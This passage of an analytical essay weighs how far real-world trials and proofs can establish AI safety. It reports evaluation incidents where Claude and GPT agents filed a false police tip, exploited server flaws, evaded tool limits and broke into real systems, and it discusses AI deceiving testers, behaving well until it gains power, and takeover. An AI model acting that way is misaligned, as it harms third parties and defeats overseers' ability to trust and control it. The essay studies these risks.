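A trial needs a comparison group, and some of the effects in premise 1 don't have one. An AI might change how a whole country votes, what its courts can handle or how much tax it collects. Researchers can't randomly assign many countries to have the AI, and a country that refuses it will differ in other ways too. They can add up smaller effects, but the sum leaves out how parties, judges and newspapers would react. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Their experiment couldn't show what would happen if one party discovered what a chatbot company was doing, or if rival chatbots argued for opposite sides.

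Some comparison groups are also disappearing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues took ChatGPT away from a few hundred people, but those people still had coworkers who used AI and still read emails that AI had helped write. Their trial estimates what one person gains by stopping, which may differ considerably from what everyone would gain if nobody had started. People who gave up AI asked others for help, which works better when the others aren't too busy or too used to asking a chatbot themselves.

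Trials are also limited by how long they take. A trial of how growing up with an AI tutor affects children as adults would take about 20 years, and the developer would have replaced the tutor many times before the first results. Researchers can instead measure reading scores after one year and hope that these predict something about adult life. Most of the chatbot trials described here ended within a few months, and the longest lasted a year.

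Trials can measure at least early changes in people's values. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made people see it as more like a friend than a tool. But if the AI has changed the values people use to judge it, their approval at the end of the trial doesn't show whether the change was good. Values also spread between people. Suppose half of a town gets an assistant that writes letters of condolence. The other half may find such letters insulting at first. If they stop minding after receiving a few dozen, a survey comparing the two halves will find no difference.

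## What real-world testing costs

Expense is probably the least serious of the problems with real-world testing that premise 4 refers to. A trial can need more communities than exist, take longer than the product stays in use, hurt somebody, or start a change that nobody can stop.

### How many clean replies a tester needs

Suppose a tester reads n replies from an assistant and finds no serious failure. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is

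(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees 300 replies without a failure can be 95% confident that the assistant fails less than once in 100 replies. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes 300,000 replies without a failure.

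Testing 300,000 replies at a cent each would cost $3,000. But an assistant that fails once in 100,000 replies and writes a billion a day will fail 10,000 times a day. Großmann therefore argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. To get down to ten failures a day, the developer would need a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, and 300 million replies without a failure to demonstrate it. Those replies would cost $3 million, which a large company could still afford. Recognising the failures would be harder, because a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would leave people with 300,000 replies to check.

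An assistant also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass such a test. One with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 replies will fail three times, on average, in 300,000 replies, and has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 2.8 million replies. A tester who finds one failure can continue, but then needs about 474,000 replies in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

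All of this assumes that the replies are independent and typical of real use, so asking the same easy question 300,000 times would show very little.

### Sixty communities

The same calculation applies to communities. Suppose a government wants to rule out a 1-in-20 chance that an assistant will seriously harm a community that adopts it, perhaps by overwhelming the local courts. Setting 3/n equal to 1/20 gives n = 60, so about 60 separate communities would have to adopt the assistant without serious harm. Ruling out a 1-in-100 chance would take about 300 communities, more than there are countries.

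For effects on the world as a whole, n is 1. The approximation is inaccurate when n is this small, but the original expression still gives p = 0.95. If the whole world adopts an assistant and nothing terrible happens, that alone rules out only a chance of harm above 95%.

Sixty towns is a lot, but larger trials have been run. Crépon and colleagues randomised 235 local job markets in France, and in the late 1990s Mexico's government tested Progresa, a programme of cash payments to poor families, in 506 villages. It is harder to find 60 communities that are really separate. Towns in the same country share a parliament, newspapers and large employers, so whatever protects or harms one is likely to affect the others. Under the formula for randomising groups, 60 towns spread evenly over six countries, with a correlation of 0.3 between towns in the same country, provide roughly as much information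 as 16 independent towns. If 16 independent towns were all unharmed, we could rule out only a chance of harm above about 17%.

Whether a government needs 60 towns depends on what the 1-in-20 chance means. It could mean that the assistant would harm about one community in 20 because of some local weakness, such as a court already short of judges. The calculation is then right, because researchers need many towns to come across a weak one. It could instead express doubt about whether the assistant is harmful anywhere. If the assistant would damage either nearly every community or none, two or three towns would be enough to show which. Most social harms presumably fall somewhere in between.

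The rule also uses only one fact about each town, which is whether it came to serious harm. Researchers who record a court's backlog every month can see it grow well before the court stops working, so they can learn more from fewer towns.

### What self-driving cars needed

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, human drivers had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by the death rate per mile is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars, driving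 day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars drive better than people takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, and one from the developer Mobileye that demonstrating a 99.9% improvement would take 30 billion. It criticises these estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

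Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles as of 2016. That was less than half of 1% of the distance required. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before the public used them. They suggested adding simulators, staged scenarios and pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

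Developers then gathered much of the evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. This comparison took fewer miles than a comparison of deaths would have, because serious injuries are much more common.

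This counts against premise 4, because the trial came before wide use, though not before all use. However, tests on public roads have hurt people. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California then suspended Cruise's permits.

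Cars are also an easy case for real-world testing, because crashes happen at a definite time and place, and their rate can be compared with that of human drivers. But crash records would not show whether cheap driverless taxis had drawn so many passengers from buses that a city cut bus routes.

### Money and time

Drug trials give some idea of what careful testing costs. Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated a median cost of $19 million for the main trials behind new drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, ran a much larger trial that gave about 16,600 women either combined hormone therapy or a placebo and followed them for an average of 5.2 years. It cost $260 million, according to Roth and colleagues (2014).

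AI trials have mostly been shorter and cheaper. For a 2025 trial of whether AI tools speed up programming, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, so their pay came to roughly $75,000.

A test on whole communities would be closer in price to the hormone trial. If everyone in 60 towns of 10,000 people received an assistant worth $20 a month for two years, the subscriptions would cost $288 million. Researchers would also have to pay for surveys, staff and measuring another 60 towns without the assistant. The trial and its figures are invented, but they suggest that a government or a large AI company could afford such a test.

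Time is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI released four successive GPT-5 models in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, it would release about 25 more during a trial as long as the hormone trial.

Flu vaccine makers change the strains in the vaccine nearly every year without repeating the large trials, because regulators treat each new version as a small variation on one they already understand. An AI developer could make the same argument for an update that doesn't change how people use its assistant. The argument gets weaker once the assistant can do new things, such as spend its user's money, because the earlier trial didn't test those abilities.

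### Tests that reached real people

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. As Fortune reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

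Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

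Many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic says that models given impossible tasks sometimes pursue them in unwanted ways. Badly designed tests therefore explain part of the behaviour but don't excuse it, since real users also ask for impossible things.

Independent testers have had similar trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent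 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and didn't think any had caused real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, and that AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring runs in real time.

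These incidents show how making a test more realistic can make it less safe. Testers can stop an agent from contacting the police by running it on a sealed network, but then they can't learn how it treats websites that nobody prepared for it. They can learn this by giving it access to the open internet, but any harm then falls on the people who run those websites. After the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Both organisations' tests are now safer but less realistic. Replaying recorded tasks with a simulated internet preserves some of the realism.

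A test can even be unsafe because the AI thinks it is in a simulation, since an AI that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude took the real world for a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake that Cannell's simbox depends on an AI making.

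Finding out what has happened also takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It then widened the search to about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This found no other case as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since built, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier works, developers may be able to recover some of the lost realism at an acceptable risk.

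### Who agrees to take part

The Philadelphia police became part of an experiment by accident, without anyone there agreeing to it, but researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately left people uninformed. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The identities the AI accounts assumed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

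The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. They argued that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, since people who know that an AI may be trying to persuade them will read its comments differently. That argument has some merit, but the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow those rules and to inform participants as far as possible, though its advice wasn't binding. The researchers' draft reported that the AI changed people's minds between three and six times as often as human commenters did, but they decided not to publish after the public reaction. The public therefore gained little reliable knowledge from an experiment on users who hadn't consented to it.

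Velez and colleagues also hid their chatbot's instructions, but their participants had signed up for a study and knew they were using an AI. This setting was less realistic than a forum full of strangers, though realistic enough to give a useful answer.

Consent is harder to get when a trial affects a whole community. A claimant can agree to try an assistant that writes benefit appeals, but the trial also affects the clerk who reads them and the neighbour who waits longer in the queue. No sizeable town could take part if everyone affected had a veto, but requiring consent only from users gives no say to the people most likely to be harmed by others' use of the assistant.

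In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology into society as an experiment, because some of its effects become known only through use. Drawing on the ethics of medical research, he proposes 16 conditions, which fall roughly into four groups, for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable.

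| Concern | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn the same things; someone monitors the effects while respecting privacy; the experimenters can and will adapt or stop; they contain the risks; they scale up deliberately; they keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in; they don't undermine society's resilience |
| Benefit and responsibility | Social benefits are reasonable to expect; it is clear who is responsible for what |
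| People's say | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimate bodies approve; subjects can influence the experiment; subjects can withdraw |
| Fairness | Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit; hazards and benefits are shared fairly; harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

The condition about democratic approval serves much of the purpose that individual consent serves in medicine. A town council could approve a trial on behalf of the clerk and the neighbour, much as it approves a new road. Withdrawal remains a problem, because a resident who stops using the assistant still lives in a town where everybody else uses it.

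The Zurich experiment fails several of these conditions, including the ones about informing people and letting them withdraw. A careful trial of an assistant in 60 towns might meet most of them. An ordinary product launch usually meets fewer, since a company that releases an assistant to everyone at once has not scaled up deliberately or asked any public body for approval.

### The law on real-world tests

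The European Union's AI Act sets similar legal conditions, but only for some systems. Its high-risk category includes systems that rank job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows companies to test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so some details may have changed.

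Under that text, a company must submit a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, though the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The company must register the test and have qualified people oversee it. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would prevent the test and the test doesn't harm the people involved. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, and must report serious incidents. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six.

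These are sensible protections for individuals, but they don't suit community trials. The time limit would rule out anything as long as the hormone trial. Reversing an AI's decision about one job applicant is much easier than reversing what employers have learned about cover letters. The rules apply to tests of high-risk systems, so a button that helps applicants write letters would probably fall outside them. A company could then release it to everyone in the EU without a testing plan, a time limit or anyone's consent to an experiment.

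### Keeping a way back

The damage a mistake does depends largely on how late people discover it. In Collingridge's dilemma of control, they discover it once the technology is hard to change. One of Collingridge's examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. The commission could have shaped the car's future easily, but it couldn't foresee the suburbs and motorways that would later make the car hard to do without.

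Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. He advised people to look for errors, keep other options open, and prefer technologies that they can change quickly and that do limited damage if they turn out to be a mistake. A benefits office, for example, might keep enough trained clerks to work without its AI assistant for a month, and occasionally do so. This costs money every year and will seem wasteful as long as the assistant works well.

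A trial helps with the dilemma only if its effects appear while it is still easy to withdraw what is being tested, as they did with the cover-letter button and OpenAI's flattering update. Other effects may appear too late. If a school stops teaching essay-writing because pupils have an assistant, it may take years to notice what they can't do, and by then some of the teachers who could teach it will have left.

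A trial can do lasting damage. Those pupils would not get those years of schooling back after the trial ended, and compensation, van de Poel's alternative, is hard to apply to a person's education.

### Releasing without a trial

If the company is going to release the system anyway, the harm from a trial should be compared with the harm from a release without one, which Premise 4 doesn't do. A release without a trial is also an experiment, but with more subjects, no comparison group and usually no agreed stopping point.

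Hormone therapy shows how badly such an experiment can go, because decades of ordinary use misled doctors about its effect on the heart. By the 1990s millions of American women were taking hormones after menopause, partly because women who took them seemed to have fewer heart attacks. Those women also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. When the Women's Health Initiative assigned the combined therapy at random, the women who took it had more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancer, though fewer broken hips. The researchers stopped the trial early, in 2002, under limits they had set in advance. Later analyses suggest that the risks depend considerably on age. Even so, Roth and colleagues estimated that the $260 million trial produced a net return of about $37 billion for the United States, mostly because fewer women became ill.

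That trial delayed nobody's treatment, since doctors went on prescribing hormones while it ran. A trial that holds up a release has a further cost, because people go without whatever good the AI would have done. Let p be the chance that the AI causes a serious harm, c the chance that the trial would catch it in time, and H the part of the harm that nobody could undo later. If the trial delays the release by T months and the AI would bring benefits worth B each month, waiting is worthwhile when

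p × c × H > T × B

If the chance of harm is 5%, a trial would catch it half the time and the trial delays release by a year, H has to exceed 40 years of benefits to justify the trial. A few months of useless cover letters would do far less harm than that, so a company could reasonably release the button and watch what happened. A lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves might well exceed the threshold. The formula leaves out who gets the benefits and who suffers the harm, but van de Poel's conditions require taking both into account.

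Developers and governments can also reduce the delay. Progresa's organisers couldn't reach every village at once, so they chose at random which would get the payments first. The rest received them about a year and a half later and served as a comparison group until then. AI companies already release many products country by country. Choosing the order at random would add little cost and would turn part of an ordinary launch into a trial, at least for effects that appear before the last countries get the product.

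Großmann warns of a different kind of delay, in which waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could hold up measures that society already needs. The alternative, monitoring AI's effects after release, is good advice where H is small or moderate, because people will be able to act on what they find. It offers less protection against an AI that could seize power as soon as it had the chance, because H then has no limit.

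## Whether tests of a weak AI say anything about a powerful one

Suppose premise 3 became false, and developers could test a new AI in a perfect copy of today's society. They would learn how employers respond to better cover letters and how many appeals reach a benefits office. But the people in the copy could switch the AI off or retrain it, as people today still can. An AI too weak to take control of the real world couldn't take control of the copy either. A stronger AI might take control but, as with Cannell's simbox, the test would be informative only if the AI believed its world was real.

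This doubt concerns alignment in the disposition sense, and more realistic simulation wouldn't remove it.

### The King Lear problem

An AI that behaves well while people have power over it may not behave well once it has power over them. Holden Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem" in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. He gives it to the two who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it.

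During testing, developers decide whether to release an AI, change it or shut it down. Later, many copies of it may be working throughout the economy with little supervision, and they may get a chance to take control permanently. An AI with almost any ambitious aim would do best to behave well during testing, so that developers don't alter it, and then act on its aim later. If it can tell the two situations apart, its behavior in testing is a poor guide to what it will do later. Nobody can responsibly test the later situation, because they would have to give the AI a real chance to overpower humanity.

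Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and could understand the software responsible. A powerful AI is too dangerous to test in the real world, and its software is much harder to understand.

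Karnofsky distinguishes the King Lear problem from the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who hid his doping through seven Tour de France wins. Armstrong was already cheating when he passed his tests. The King Lear problem can arise without any lie, because an AI might sincerely behave well and still act differently once it had power, as people sometimes do. Even a perfect lie detector, which would have caught Armstrong, wouldn't identify such an AI.

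### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more emphasis on what happens after a failure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called the first use of an AI capable of killing everyone the "first critical try". Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument at length. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument has four steps:

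- At some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people.
- Until then, people can experiment only on AI that couldn't do this, and that would realise it couldn't if it reasoned correctly.
- Crossing that point changes the conditions so much that methods which worked before may fail.
- If they fail badly enough, nobody will be left to try again.

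It follows that people have to get the methods right the first time, using evidence from different conditions.

The first step is a forecast. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The second and fourth steps are nearly true by definition, and most of the dispute is about the third.

Yudkowsky supports this argument with examples from engineering. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but their tests on Earth hadn't reproduced that long a period without gravity. Yudkowsky thinks researchers understand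 what happens inside an AI far less well.

Another example is a mistake that disables the means of correcting it. Engineers could update the software of Viking 1, a Mars lander, by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that aimed its antenna, so no further update could reach the lander. Similarly, a company's plan to withdraw a dangerous AI may fail if the AI can interfere with the withdrawal.

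But by then Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years. People sometimes succeed at things they can't retry, and Yudkowsky says this is because good engineers attempt only what they understand well. The examples show that careful people can fail on a first attempt, but not how likely failure is with AI.

Yudkowsky claims that we won't learn enough from experiments on weaker AI, though critics sometimes take him to mean that we'll learn nothing. As one commenter on the essay points out, the disagreement is about how much of what we learn from weak systems applies to powerful ones, and the essay doesn't settle it.

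### Why no finite set of tests is enough for a guarantee

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks testing can never establish alignment. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan compares two rules an AI might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date would have the same result under both rules. Since there are infinitely many rules like the second, no amount of testing can single out the first.

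That date has passed, but anyone can replace it with a later one. One weakness of the argument is that it works against any prediction. Everything people know about bread fits the rule that bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and it doesn't make eating bread unreasonable. The AI case is more worrying because gaining power over humanity, unlike reaching next Tuesday, is a real change in circumstances, and an AI with hidden aims would have a motive to wait for it.

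Arvan recommends controlling AI the way societies control people, through policing and incentives. But this assumes that an AI that responds to deterrence now will keep responding to it, which is the kind of inference the argument rules out.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, proves two theorems about the limits of checking. The first applies even to a checker that can examine the AI's internal workings. Assuming P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no checker for ordinary neural networks can always be right and always finish in a reasonable time. For systems that can run any possible program, no checker can always be right, however long it takes. Today's language models fall under the milder result for ordinary neural networks because they can read only a limited amount of text at once.

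The second theorem is about testing on a finite number of inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a simple system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if x is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05, so a system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't. The two systems give different answers only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who asks about a thousand numbers outside that range can't tell them apart. To be sure of never approving a misaligned system, the tester has to reject both.

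If the tester asks n questions, at least one gap between them must be 1/(n + 1) wide or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that gap. The tester will then wrongly reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least this wide:

1 / (2(n + 1))

With 9 questions the range is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.0005. More questions shrink it but never eliminate it.

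This is a worst case, because it puts the boundary where the tester didn't look. A tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 needs to ask only about x = 0.05, because any system that answers "yes" has a threshold below 0.05 and is aligned. This test would wrongly reject only a system whose threshold was exactly 0.05. With a real AI, nobody knows where the boundary is, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 pieces of words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 pieces.

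Together, the theorems mean that a checker can have any two of these properties but not all three: it is fast, it never approves a misaligned system, and it never rejects an aligned one.

| What the checker gives up | What it can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Give a certain answer, though it may take impossibly long | Exact checks of small networks |
| Approving every aligned system | Approve a system with certainty, but only for a limited range of inputs | Calculating limits on a network's possible outputs |
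| Certainty | Give a quick answer with some chance of error | Ordinary safety tests |

Agarwal also tried the middle approach on a tiny network with 32 internal units. The method could prove that the network obeyed a simple rule on up to 49% of the relevant inputs, but not on 64% or more. This is weak support for the theorem because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the proof may have failed because the network broke the rule somewhere.

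### What ordinary tests can still show

These theorems are about guarantees, and the standard for a guarantee can be extremely strict. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a system as unaligned if it would give an unacceptable response to even one possible input. Hardly anyone would count as honest by that standard, yet people have good reasons to trust some accountants more than others. Großmann also notes that worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check. Agarwal wants developers to say which inputs a test result covers and how likely it is to be wrong. The rule of three gives this kind of answer.

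How much a test shows about hidden aims depends on how often an AI with such aims would give itself away. Let p be the probability, before testing, that an AI has hidden aims, and let s be the chance that such an AI slips up in any one test. If an AI without hidden aims always passes, and the tests are independent, the probability that an AI has hidden aims after it passes n tests is

p(1 − s)ⁿ / (p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p)

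Suppose the probability that an AI has hidden aims is 50% before testing. If an AI with hidden aims would slip up in 5% of tests, 100 passes reduce that probability to about 0.6%. If it would never slip up, the probability is still 50% after a million passes. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal result related to the second case. When a model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite number of tests doesn't establish that it is aligned.

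So a developer can't learn much about a particular AI from a theorem that some possible AI would pass every test. The developer needs to know whether s is nearer to 5% or to zero. The formula also applies only to an AI that already has hidden aims, not to one that would change after gaining power.

### Whether each release tests the next

One reply to Yudkowsky is that capability grows in steps, so people can learn from each AI before building a stronger one. Comments on the 2026 essay quote three researchers who had made this reply to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith says people might catch AIs attempting to take over, and learn from those attempts. In terms of the formula, they expect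 s to be well above zero for a while.

There is some evidence for this. Karnofsky worried that researchers had almost no deceptive AI systems to study, and compared their position to studying human medicine using only mice. Researchers now have many more examples, such as models that pretended to search the web while using the browser as a calculator, and agents that got around restrictions in Anthropic's and AISI's tests. People caught these while the damage was small.

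The reply assumes that clumsy deception comes before competent deception, that developers have time to respond in between, and that their response fixes the cause. If developers train a model not to deceive them and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky points out that the test results could look the same in both cases.

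What tests show about one version of a model must also hold for the next. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, researchers at the University of Southern California and Google, argue that testing a model from the outside can't guarantee anything about how it will behave after an update. They cite evidence that a little further training, even on harmless examples, can remove a model's safeguards. Developers can deal with this for most updates by testing the new version too, but they can't do so safely if the new version is the first that could take over.

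### Looking inside the model

Another reply is that researchers can study a model's dispositions without waiting for it to act on them. Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations to find out what it represents and why it responds as it does. This would be like reading Volkswagen's software instead of driving the car. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, because it could reveal a problem early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

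Interpretability can work as a test only if researchers can recognise a dangerous aim in the AI's calculations and the AI can't disguise it. Karnofsky thinks it would be quite a bit harder for an AI to disguise its inner workings than to behave deceptively, but that a superintelligent AI might manage it. Arvan objects that interpretability has the same limitation as other tests, since researchers can examine a model in only a tiny share of the situations it might face.

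That objection is too strong as a general rule. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load it has never carried, because they have a good theory of steel. With a comparable theory of AI models, researchers could predict behaviour in situations they had never observed. Without one, they might find a plan the AI already has but miss a disposition it would develop only after gaining power.

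Karnofsky also suggests that if researchers could make AIs reliably honest, they could ask one whether another would disempower humanity given the chance. This would help only if the AI knew the answer, and it might not, just as an honest person can be badly wrong about how power would change a friend or themselves.

### Limiting what one failure can do

Institutions can also prevent an AI from gaining unlimited power, which makes it less important to know what it would do with that power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They favour a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one of them, and argue that resilience is the most neglected. For example, a bank that requires two people to approve every large transfer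 has some protection against a dishonest AI even if nobody has detected the dishonesty. The bank can test this protection directly by having someone try to get around it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the same researchers, rejects treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. In that view, the first critical try isn't inevitable.

Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, takes the possibility of a takeover more seriously but also thinks people may be able to avoid some critical tries. People can prevent one AI agent from taking over alone by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent. Carlsmith expects other routes to a takeover, such as many agents cooperating, to be harder to rule out if superhuman agents work throughout the economy.

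The institutional reply assumes that AI gains power mainly when people grant it, and that people's defences keep working under attack. Defences can fail, as King Lear found when his daughters took away the hundred knights he had kept after giving up his kingdom. Having several superintelligent AIs keep each other in check might work, but Yudkowsky argues that people wouldn't get another try if it failed. Resilience is therefore a much better answer to failures that people survive than to an AI that can disable the defences first.

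### Proof instead of testing

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no set of tests can do. Agarwal's theorems rule out a method that checks every possible AI quickly and perfectly, but developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) for building AI from components already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to establish alignment afterwards.

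*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Proof works well for some narrow properties, such as the absence of memory errors. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and attackers often exploit such errors. To prove that a program has none, engineers need a world model that covers only the programming language and the computer. The specification is short and doesn't involve anyone's values or reactions. Engineers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems,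 including a helicopter with people on board.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is spending £59 million on this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

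The programme has since become narrower. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA said it would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI was improving so quickly. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to developing tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has made cybersecurity the first application. According to its programme page, ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses that combine software with physical systems. The programme will end in late 2027.

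This is a sensible response to events, and progress in software verification could make society considerably safer. But it means the programme has advanced most where the world model is easiest to write.

### The model of society comes back

A world model that covers harms to society has to include people. Suppose Freelancer.com had wanted a proof that its cover-letter button would reduce the correlation between tailored letters and replies by no more than a tenth. That specification is clear enough, but the proof would have required a mathematical description of how employers respond once anyone can produce a tailored letter. If that description had assumed that employers would keep trusting letters as before, the conclusion could have been false even if the proof contained no errors.

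More generally, let e be the greatest chance of harm that the proof allows within the world model, and m the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm in the real world ≤ e + m

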